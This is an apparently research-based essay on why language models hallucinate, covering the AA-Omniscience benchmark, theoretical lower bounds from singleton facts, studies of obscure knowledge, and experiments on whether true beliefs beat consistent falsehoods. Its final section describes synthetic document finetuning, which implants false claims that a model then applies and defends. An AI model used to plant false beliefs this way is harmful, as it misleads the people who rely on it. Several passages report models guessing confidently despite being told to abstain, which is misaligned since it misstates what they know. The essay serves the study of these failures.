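The best-known test that does both comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. Models answer from memory, without the web. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

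Another model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton, and the right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, while a model that says it would need to check a table has not attempted the question. From the number of correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and unattempted (*a*) questions, the benchmark calculates three figures:

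- Accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 · (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, rather than among all its answers. A model that gets 90% of the questions right and guesses wrongly on the rest therefore has a rate of 100%, while one that never answers has a rate of zero. The net score subtracts one point for each error, so answering raises the expected score when the model's confidence is above 50%.

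Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best net score was 4.8, for Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. The paper also found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than Claude 4.1 Opus, at 39% against 36%. But GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, against 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus, and answered nearly half of all the questions wrongly.

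Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026 the company introduced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out many that models had come to answer easily, so its scores cannot be compared with earlier ones. On the leaderboard that autumn, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1's net score was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which means it still guessed on roughly 69% of those it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Argon was not among the three models with the best net scores, so its net score was at most 46. Because it made so few errors, its accuracy cannot have been much above 49%, considerably lower than Claude Fable 5.1's.

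Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if it does more.

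### Knowledge and the disposition to answer

Low measurement density explains why a model lacks Kalai's birthday, but not why it gives a date anyway. A confident error of this kind also requires a tendency to answer when the information is missing. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so it never hallucinates despite having very little information.

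On the older version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis measured an accuracy of 56% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the successor's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower. Since the two models got almost the same share of questions right, the drop came from how the newer one responded to the questions it didn't get right. A drop that large, with no gain in accuracy, is hard to explain if hallucinations are simply gaps in knowledge.

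The tendency to answer when uncertain can also get stronger as models improve. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, again on the older version of the benchmark. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the two changes cancelled out in the net score. The newer model attempted 93.4% of the questions, despite being told to answer only when confident. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes a similar change in Claude Opus 5, which answered more often when it was uncertain. Its hallucination rate rose 14 points, to 50%, although its overall benchmark result improved.

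As with the invented microbes, a more capable model is not always better at acknowledging gaps in its knowledge. But a model that guesses because its graders rewarded guessing may still be able to detect those gaps, and the fall between the two Gemini models suggests that developers can change this behaviour quickly when they try.

Unlike a mistaken belief about one person's birthday, a habit of guessing shows up on any question the model doesn't know the answer to. A developer can therefore test the habit on thousands of questions with known answers, without including the many facts that nobody will ever check, provided that what the model learns carries over to those facts.

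### Learning to abstain in untested fields

To train a model to abstain, a developer can ask it for people's birthdays and give one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and minus one for a wrong answer. Answering earns close to a full point for Einstein's birthday but loses about 0.99 points on average for a birthday the model knows nothing about, so the updates make "I don't know" more probable in the second case. The model isn't given its chance of being right, so the updates have to strengthen some internal sign of ignorance, such as no date standing out from the others, and connect it with abstaining.

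The aim is for the model to answer when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstain when it is below, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. A tester can check this by varying the threshold and counting right and wrong answers at each setting, without asking the model for a probability. A model that abstains from an exact answer can still give a less specific one. If it has learned only that a person's birthday is in autumn, it can answer "autumn" instead of naming 30 September.

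Teaching a model more facts does not reliably reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zorik Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered a model's hallucination rate and later raised it. One plausible reason is that a model rewarded for stating facts it had not previously learned also learns to answer when it lacks the relevant information.

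Competition between developers now favours abstaining slightly more than it did in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a widely followed overall index in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for another 5%. Under these weights, for a model that gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 10%, one more guess raises the index score only if it has a better than 53% chance of being right. Most other tests in the index give no comparable reward for admitting ignorance.

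Whether a model also abstains in fields that nobody tests depends on which sign of ignorance it has learned to use. If it abstains because nothing stands out in its memory, it should do so as reliably in an obscure branch of botany as in tax law. If it has learned that certain kinds of question tend to be hard, such as those about section numbers in statutes, it may abstain on those and keep guessing about botany.

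The closest evidence from 2026 is a comparison, on version 1.1 of the benchmark, between questions that Artificial Analysis has published, which developers could have used in training, and questions it keeps private. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was only 0.2 points. Whatever the models have learned about when to answer therefore also works on questions they could not have practised on. But both sets cover the same topics, and the same kind of program wrote them, so the comparison provides little evidence about fields the benchmark does not cover.

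The best models' success with the invented microbes in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* suggests that a general sign of ignorance does exist. But a gap in knowledge is probably easiest to notice when the name appears nowhere in the training text. It is harder to notice for a real species with two or three papers about it, because the name is familiar and the model has some related facts to build an answer from.

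When AA-Omniscience launched, no model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and science. Differences in knowledge could account for much of this variation, but a good score in one field is still a poor guarantee of a good score in another. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model they classed as reliable may not be reliable on other questions or at other levels of difficulty.

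A better experiment would train a model to abstain in some fields and measure its guesses in fields left out of that training. It would report results separately for subjects that never appeared in the text the model learned from and subjects that appeared once or twice. The second group matters more for thinly documented fields. If the only paper on a species gives the wrong habitat, a model that has learned the paper well will state that habitat with confidence. Training the model to abstain when no answer stands out will not prevent this error, because the wrong answer does stand out.

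## Facts that appear once: obscure people, places and small fields

A model has only one chance to learn each fact about a species with one published paper or a person with one obituary. By counting the facts that appear only once in the training data, theorists can also estimate, before anyone asks the model a question, how often it will generate falsehoods.

### Estimating what is missing

Suppose someone reads ten sentences, picked at random from a large collection, that each give one person's birthday. Four are about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about a baker, a nurse and a surveyor. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next sentence will be about someone new is three in ten, the share of sentences about a person who has appeared exactly once. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

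This is because any of the ten sentences could have come last. Any of the seven about Einstein or Curie would have repeated a person the reader already knew, while each of the other three would have introduced a new one. The last sentence would therefore have introduced a new person in three cases out of ten, and the chance for the next sentence should be about the same. Three of the five people appear only once, but the estimate is 30% rather than 60% because it counts sentences, not people.

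More text does not necessarily bring this figure close to zero. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out that when a few items account for most mentions, a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Public meeting minutes, for example, are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats.

### A floor under the error rate

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who wrote that paper, used the count of singletons to prove a lower bound on hallucination. With a probability of at least 1 − *d*, a model's hallucination rate is at least

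singleton rate − calibration error − 3*e*<sup>−*m*</sup>/*d* − √(6 ln(6/*d*)/*N*).

The hallucination rate here is the share of the model's unprompted statements that are false, counting only statements about one kind of arbitrary fact, such as birthdays or lunches. *N* is the number of training documents, and the singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by *N*. The allowed chance of failure is *d*, and *m* measures how rare truths are, with false statements of this kind outnumbering true ones by at least *e*<sup>*m*</sup> to one.

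The bound comes from the singleton rate, which estimates how much of any further text would state facts missing from the training text. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to statements absent from that text, but it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Since far more of them are false, the false ones receive nearly all of that probability.

Take a million documents with 200,000 singletons, a calibration error of 0.03, *d* = 0.05 and *m* = 20. At that value of *m*, falsehoods outnumber truths by about 485 million to one, so the third term is only about 0.0000001. The last term is √(6 ln 120/1,000,000), or about 0.005. The floor is therefore

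0.2 − 0.03 − 0.0000001 − 0.005 ≈ 0.165,

and at least 16.5% of what the model generates will be false. The errors need not concern the 200,000 singletons, which the model may have learned perfectly. Their number only indicates how much the text left out.

The floor depends heavily on calibration, and Kalai and colleagues explain why a model should be roughly calibrated after pretraining. Their measure of calibration error equals the rate at which the loss would change if the probability of every statement the model already rates as likely were scaled up. If that rate isn't zero, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Post-training has other goals, so an assistant can fall below the floor by giving up calibration.

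Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The 50% rate at all singletons fits the bound if the calibration error there is also around 50%, and calibration error did rise with the share of singletons. Miao and Kearns then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the text, which made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their hallucinations.

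### Where the bound fails

Some of the assumptions are harmless. Kalai and Vempala allow at most one fact per document, mainly to keep the notation short. They also assume that all the training text is true. Real text contains errors, which a model may copy, so dropping this assumption would normally mean more false statements from the model.

The bound also assumes that documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change. If fifty websites copy an obituary, its facts no longer count as singletons. The count then understates how much the text is missing, and the bound comes out too low. Developers remove many duplicates before training, which reduces this problem.

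The assumption that truths are rare matters more. It suits citations, because false combinations of authors, titles and journals far outnumber real ones. For birthdays there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term becomes 3/(364 × 0.05), or about 0.165, which is enough to cancel the lower bound in the example. On yes-or-no questions, with one false answer for each true one, the third term is even larger, so the bound is again uninformative. Models may still get such questions wrong, but this formula doesn't show that they must.

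The most important assumption is regularity, which means that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The strong form of the theorem also assumes that they have the same expected frequency in further text. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model has no basis for preferring one unseen lunch to another if nobody's lunches follow a pattern. But if she eats the same sandwich there every Tuesday, the model can predict next week's lunch from earlier ones, and the theorem's lower bound no longer holds for her lunches.

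Kalai and Vempala allow for mild patterns by multiplying the third term by a factor *r*, which limits how much likelier the likeliest unseen statement can be than the average one. In the example, an *r* of one million lowers the floor from 16.5% to about 4%, and an *r* of 1.4 million removes it. A strong pattern can easily exceed these limits, making one statement millions of times likelier than a random alternative.

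Regularity depends on the facts and the text rather than on the learner, so where it holds, better reasoning doesn't lower the floor.

### Abstentions and very large texts

The 2025 version of the theorem, by Kalai and colleagues, adds prompts and the answer "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible ones, and the training text sometimes gives it and sometimes abstains. A singleton is now a question that the text answers exactly once, not counting abstentions. With 99% probability, the error rate is at least

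singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − calibration error,

where *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays *E* is 364 and the second term is only about 0.005, so this version works where the older one gives nothing. In return it needs more text. With a million documents and the same singleton rate and calibration error as before, the floor is just under 5%. With a billion documents it is about 16%.

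Allowing a model to abstain does not remove the minimum error rate, because a calibrated model abstains about as often as abstentions appear in its training text, rather than whenever it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated learner can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, so no theorem of this kind could set the minimum much higher.

The original work left open the possibility that enough text would eliminate hallucinations. If unseen statements are equally likely to be true but may differ in how often they come up, the third term of the older bound grows in proportion to *N*. In the worked example, the floor would disappear by two million documents.

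Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, closed this gap with a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the total probability a model gives to statements absent from its training text. Under the weaker assumption, they prove that nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods, however large the text is. With *m* = 20 and *d* = 0.05, the share is above 99.9999%. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements puts most of it on false ones, because there are so many of them, and a model that concentrates it on a few has no means of selecting the true ones.

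More text may still help, since a model trained on a fuller record may need to go beyond it less often. When Das and Srivastava express their result in terms of the facts missing from the text, they divide the missing share by the number of facts plus one. With a million facts, the guaranteed minimum is close to zero. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a model must go beyond its text, though it is strong evidence of what happens when one does.

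They also tried it on n-gram models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each generated text could be a review, and the failure rate closely followed the innovation rate. Passing for a review is a very weak test of truth, though. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether statements are true could let a model innovate with fewer hallucinations. This matters for scientific discovery, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) applies the same framework to that subject.

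### What better reasoning can supply

Regularity can hold for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, so the floor applies to them. The floor doesn't apply to systematic facts such as arithmetic, because regularity fails when a rule makes some unseen statements far more likely to be true than others.

The best evidence for this division comes from Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tested 201 models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Li chose questions whose answers can't be worked out from a rule, such as the year a museum opened. Among open models of known size, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. At a given size, accuracy rose by only 0.13 points per month of later release, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends more on reasoning, models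 of a given size gained about two points a month.

Between late 2023 and mid-2026, developers found ways to make a model of fixed size reason much better, but not to fit more obscure facts into it. They can still build larger models to hold more of these facts. For years Li had asked new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest run by students at a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o recognized the contest but invented its challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

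Letting a model reason before it answers helped with some of Li's questions, mostly those of medium difficulty. It didn't help at the most obscure level, where the typical model got about 8% right and the best ones got 22% to 28%.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia by showing them each article's text up to the point where the answer appeared. They then asked ordinary questions about the same facts, in different wordings and in both directions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones.

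Reasoning narrowed that difference considerably. In models built to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. Reasoning therefore helps a model find arbitrary facts it has already learned, rather than work out ones it has never seen. Even the least visited pages in this test were Wikipedia articles, though. Most people and places don't have one, so models probably fail to store facts about them much more often.

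Models can also get systematic facts wrong when the subject is obscure. *CommonWhy* (2026) tests causal reasoning about well-known and obscure subjects, using the same rules for both. Models did worse on the obscure ones, and even their correct answers contained more invented details. A model that has learned a rule can still apply it to a wrong fact.

### Obscure people and things

*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), a set of questions about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, credits two studies from 2023 with establishing that language models do better on popular subjects. Such work usually measures popularity by Wikipedia statistics because most developers don't publish their training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often names occur in the training text of open models and found that the counts correlate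 strongly with Wikipedia popularity, so Wikipedia statistics seem to be a reasonable substitute.

Newer measurements show that whether a model knows a fact depends on how often the text states that particular fact, and the subject's popularity is only a rough guide to this. For each of 345 computer scientists, Li asked each model for the person's field and one genuine paper, system, institution or co-author. On average, models recognised 7% of researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000. But citation measures explained only about a third of the variation. Models recognised 44% of researchers in programming languages and 18% of those in computer architecture, although the second group had slightly more citations. Li suggests that some fields produce more tutorials, course materials and blog posts, though the study didn't measure these.

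Li compared how often models could name an institution or place with how often they could correctly date its founding or opening. Li measured prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the institution or place.

| Language editions | Correct name | Correct year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6 to 15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Thousands of texts may name a famous bridge, but very few give its opening date. Models were about 31 points worse on the founding years of towns and villages than the places' prominence would predict, probably because the date tends to appear only in the history section of an article. They gave wrong years for 37% to 47% of the questions about dates, but wrong answers to fewer than 1% of those about capitals. Guessing a year is easy because any four-digit number in a plausible range looks like one.

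A model's statements about obscure subjects are not necessarily less accurate than its statements about popular ones. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted models to list every fact they could about 600 subjects, divided into three groups by popularity, and to return an empty list for unfamiliar subjects. They checked the statements against Wikipedia and web pages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the reference facts for the least popular group and 47% for the most popular, but the sources supported 69% of its statements about the least popular group and 62% about the most popular. For DeepSeek V3.2, both shares increased with popularity, the share of supported statements from 37% to 48%.

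GPT-5.4 apparently produced fewer and more cautious statements about obscure subjects. In another part of the study, it returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski attribute to deliberate abstention rather than ignorance. But when given 100 subjects that don't exist, it still made up 213 statements about 22 of them, while DeepSeek V3.2 made up 1,944 about 43.

### Thinly documented places

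The same pattern holds for countries and regions. *NaijaFacts* (2026) compares models' accuracy on questions about Nigeria, the United States and the United Kingdom, asked in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. In English, models averaged about 50% on the United States and 49% on the United Kingdom, but 30 points lower on Nigeria. In Yoruba the gap was 16 points. It narrowed because switching from English to Yoruba lowered accuracy on all three countries, but by only 9 points on Nigeria, where accuracy was already low, compared with 22 to 24 points on the other two.

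*NaijaFacts* concludes that online prominence can't explain the deficit, because far more is online about the United States than about the United Kingdom and models score the same on both. This counts against the total amount of text about a country as an explanation. But that total is a poor measure of how often the text states the tested facts, just as a bridge's fame is a poor guide to how often people mention its opening year. The typical British fact in the test may be as well documented as the typical American one, and the typical Nigerian fact much less so.

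Some local knowledge seems to be missing altogether. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) identifies regional questions on which a group of 23 models did no better than chance in either English or the local language, and finds that these questions cluster in particular countries. Across all regional questions, four leading models were 4 to 10 points more accurate in the original language than in English, while 18 of 20 open models were more accurate in English. A model that has learned a fact in one language therefore can't always recall it in another.

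Thin documentation is also a problem within rich countries. *CARTE* (2026) tests models on France and finds that they answer more accurately about the capital region and the country as a whole than about other regions. Among topics with enough questions, they score highest on institutions and lowest on local demography, planning, heritage and farming. Scores from three families of models put the regions in the same order, which suggests that the cause is the text they share rather than a weakness of one developer's methods. Models specialised in French did not do systematically better on regional words than general models of the same size, presumably because French text collections contain just as little regional French.

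None of these studies counted the facts that appear only once in the models' training text, so they don't test the bound directly. But they found the most errors where one would expect the most missing facts.

### How many errors, and which ones last

A singleton count doesn't show whether errors will persist. A model that gives a new wrong date for Kalai's birthday each time has the same error rate on that question as one with a stable false belief that it is 3 July. The bound doesn't distinguish between the two models or show whether further training would replace 3 July with the right date or another wrong one.

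The theory also leaves out errors that may be especially hard to correct. Its theorems assume that the training text is true, and in Kalai and Vempala's framework a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the source of that text. If a model repeats a wrong habitat from the only paper on a species, the error therefore doesn't count as a hallucination. No second paper contradicts the first, so correction would have to come from what else the model has learned about the species' relatives, its diet or the local climate.

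## Whether well-tested knowledge corrects untested beliefs

The best argument against worrying about sparse measurement is that facts depend on each other. If the only paper on a fish gives the wrong habitat, what a model has learned about related fish and nearby lakes may conflict with that claim. A capable learner would then need far fewer direct measurements than there are facts to learn.

### A sum and a birthday

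How much well-tested knowledge helps correct a false belief depends on what follows from the belief. A lot follows from 222 + 222 = 555, the false sum in Yudkowsky's example. A learner that accepted it along with the rest of arithmetic could subtract 444 from both sides to get 0 = 111, then divide by 111 to get 0 = 1. It would also have to accept that doubling a whole number can give an odd result, and that two $222 plane tickets cost $555. Textbooks, invoices and computer programs contradict such claims all the time, even if none of them contains this particular sum.

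The belief that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July implies very little. A model with this belief would get Kalai's star sign wrong and, between July and the real birthday in autumn, would overstate Kalai's age by a year. An August news article that included Kalai's age could therefore count against the belief, but only if the model also had the correct year of birth.

Most beliefs about thinly documented subjects are less connected to other beliefs than the sum is, but more connected than the birthday, which is almost isolated. A fish's habitat affects its diet, its predators and the temperatures it tolerates, so a model could reject a paper's claim that a tropical fish lives in the Arctic Ocean. If a paper named the wrong lake in the right region, all the model's other knowledge might fit that lake equally well.

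In the list of dangers on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky uses the sum to explain why he thinks it would be hard to build an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. He contrasts this with giving a system an opinion on something its core was previously neutral about. Arithmetic determines the answer to 222 + 222 but has no bearing on Kalai's birthday, so the example gives no reason to expect training to correct the date.

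Even with the sum, training might not correct the error, because it compares the model's predictions with text and never compares its beliefs with each other. A contradiction between two beliefs therefore doesn't raise the loss by itself. A model could memorise "555" as the answer to one odd question and use ordinary addition for everything else, including the plane tickets, so that it was wrong about the sum but right about all its consequences. Training on the consequences can correct the sum only if the model works out both with the same mechanism, however closely the two are related in the world.

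Yudkowsky expects that a system trained on enough arithmetic will use shared machinery of this kind. A plausible reason is that one rule for addition takes less space to store than a long list of sums, and every exception to the rule takes extra space. If training generally favoured whatever took the least space to store, true beliefs would have an advantage even where nobody tested them, as long as the truth was more regular than the errors.

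### Scattered errors and consistent errors

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this idea on transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. The main experiment used 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the training text with one correct solution and one wrong one, so frequency favored neither. Krestnikov trained the models from scratch and varied the kind of error in the wrong solutions.

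In one version, the errors were random. One derivation might simplify 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15, and the next might make an unrelated error. In another version, all the errors on problems of the same type came from a single false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*. A model can predict random errors only by memorising each one, but it can predict consistent errors by learning the false rule, which is about as simple as the true one.

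Researchers usually measure a preference for the truth by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov points out that this is misleading when a problem has many possible wrong answers. Suppose there are ten, and a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The correct answer beats any single wrong answer by ten to one, although the model is no more likely to be right than wrong. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong answers that the problem generator could have produced:

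share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(false))

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%, however many wrong answers there are. These were the correct answer's average shares:

| Parameters | Against random errors | Against a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
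| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the models modestly favored the truth over random errors. Models of that size scored 59.4% on a second set of problems from a different generator. The usual comparison with a single wrong answer would have suggested a much stronger preference, since the models favored the correct answer 87% of the time in that comparison.

The low figures for the smaller models don't show that they favor false answers, because small models give some probability to answers that never appeared in training, which lowers the correct answer's share. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems without any false rule, the correct answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64% at 3.5 million.

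The models showed no preference for the truth over the consistent false rules at any size. Their shares were a little below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

When errors followed a consistent false rule, frequency determined which solution was preferred. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors gained much less from being in the majority. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer a share of 36%, compared with the 20% that would have matched its frequency.

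One false rule did lose to the correct answer. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in each derivation and left the other steps correct. The correct answer's share against this rule was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The models may have kept learning ordinary arithmetic from the correct steps around the error, which would make this rule a more connected belief than the others, but the experiment wasn't designed to check that.

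### What makes a falsehood survive

The first version of the paper argued that models favour whichever set of answers is easier to compress, meaning that a shorter description can reproduce it. This would have given true beliefs the general advantage that the economy argument depends on. Krestnikov has since withdrawn the claim because both experiments behind it measured something else.

One experiment replaced the single false rule with two and chose between them at random for each problem. The smallest model then gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one in 79% of pairs, up from 47%, but the correct answer's share of the total probability stayed at 48%. The model had only divided the same amount of probability between two wrong answers, making each less probable, so the 79% doesn't show that the errors had become harder to compress. The other experiment made the false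 rule longer, from one stored number to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share rose from 56% to 72% against the one false answer in the training text, but fell from 56% to 51% against all the answers the rule could have produced.

A later experiment suggests that the outcome depends on whether a model can predict the false answer. Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on problems with about 17 possible wrong answers each. When the generator picked the wrong answer at random, the correct answer's share was 54% to 57%. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, a pattern that models can learn, the share fell to between 43% and 45%. When the error depended on all the numbers in the problem, in a way that no model learned, the share was again above 50%.

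At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the false answer that followed the pattern, so the low overall share doesn't mean that the models came to prefer the false answers. The share was low because the other wrong answers also received probability, and the models may have been less sure of their arithmetic. The difference may also have arisen because the two versions used different problems, and Krestnikov's saved results can't separate these explanations.

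A test on Wikipedia shows why consistent falsehoods are hard for models to detect. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs and consistently replaced every name in half of the training text, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. The test did not correct for the false paragraphs being longer on average, but one would expect this result. Consistent renaming preserves the connections between facts, so nothing else in the altered text contradicts the false names.

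The most direct test of connected beliefs is a small one near the end of the paper. Krestnikov took the tasks with a false rule and added checks that depended on another kind of problem, which gave the rule more ways to fail. Models with 3.5 million parameters then preferred the correct solution in 71% of pairs, up from 47%, and those with 86 million in about 60%, up from 51%. Adding correct problems from other fields also helped with derivatives. The smallest model's score rose from 35% to 56% when these problems made up a quarter of the text, though the benefit shrank when they made up half. These results match what the argument from connections predicts, but they rely on the comparison with a single wrong answer, which Krestnikov showed to be unreliable, and the paper doesn't report the share for them.

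### Training false claims into a large model

Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge, so they had nothing well tested that could have counted against a false rule. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a model with extensive well-tested knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They trained 24 false claims into it, one claim at a time, and sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility.

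| Grade | Number of claims | What the model already knows against them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | 5 | Nothing specific | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Reports of particular events | The Jedek language of Malaysia died out in March 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
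| Egregious | 9 | Basic knowledge of the world | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |

The egregious claims even include a relative of Yudkowsky's sum, according to which 2 + 2 has different results in different places.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote a description of a world in which it was true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. Another model turned the description into 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They call this method synthetic document finetuning. They compared it with stating the claim in the prompt and with directly editing a few of the model's weights.

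To find out whether the model really believed a claim or only repeated it, they tested three aspects of what they call belief depth:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the claim in other tasks. One false claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.
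- **Robustness** is whether the claim survives scrutiny. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns.
- **Internal representation** is whether the model's internal activity treats the claim as true. The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones by looking at this activity.

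These are stricter tests than asking the same question ten times. The test of generality shows whether the model has connected the claim to its other knowledge.

### Plausible claims and impossible ones

The model mostly treated claims from synthetic documents as real knowledge when they were below the egregious grade. It applied them in tasks that never mentioned them, usually failed to recognize them as errors, and defended them in debate, often trying to persuade its opponent with details from the invented documents. A claim stated only in the prompt also influenced the model's work, but the model often dropped it under pressure. Editing the weights directly seldom produced a coherent belief.

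In one debate, the model claimed that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. In fact, 59% voted against the amendment. The opponent spent much of the debate arguing that such a narrow result was unlikely to have had such immediate legal effects, and the model cited turnout in rural counties in reply. General knowledge of politics is little help against this claim because a narrow win was possible, so refuting it requires a record of the vote.

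The probe results were similar. Ordinary probes classified most of the false claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. In a harder test, the researchers trained 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller Llama model and built probes specifically to find the false ones. These probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. A probe can catch a claim even if the model doesn't treat it as false. For example, the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, which may have left a trace that the probes detected.

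Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. The model that had learned the inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

The law of gravity is about as connected to other beliefs as a belief can be. Under an inverse-cube law, for example, the planets could not keep stable orbits. The model must still have had the correct law, or enough of the related physics to recognise the error, yet it kept using the wrong law in its calculations. It had two incompatible beliefs and used one or the other depending on the question. Well-tested knowledge therefore limited the false belief without removing it, just as a model could answer 555 to one sum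 and still add correctly everywhere else.

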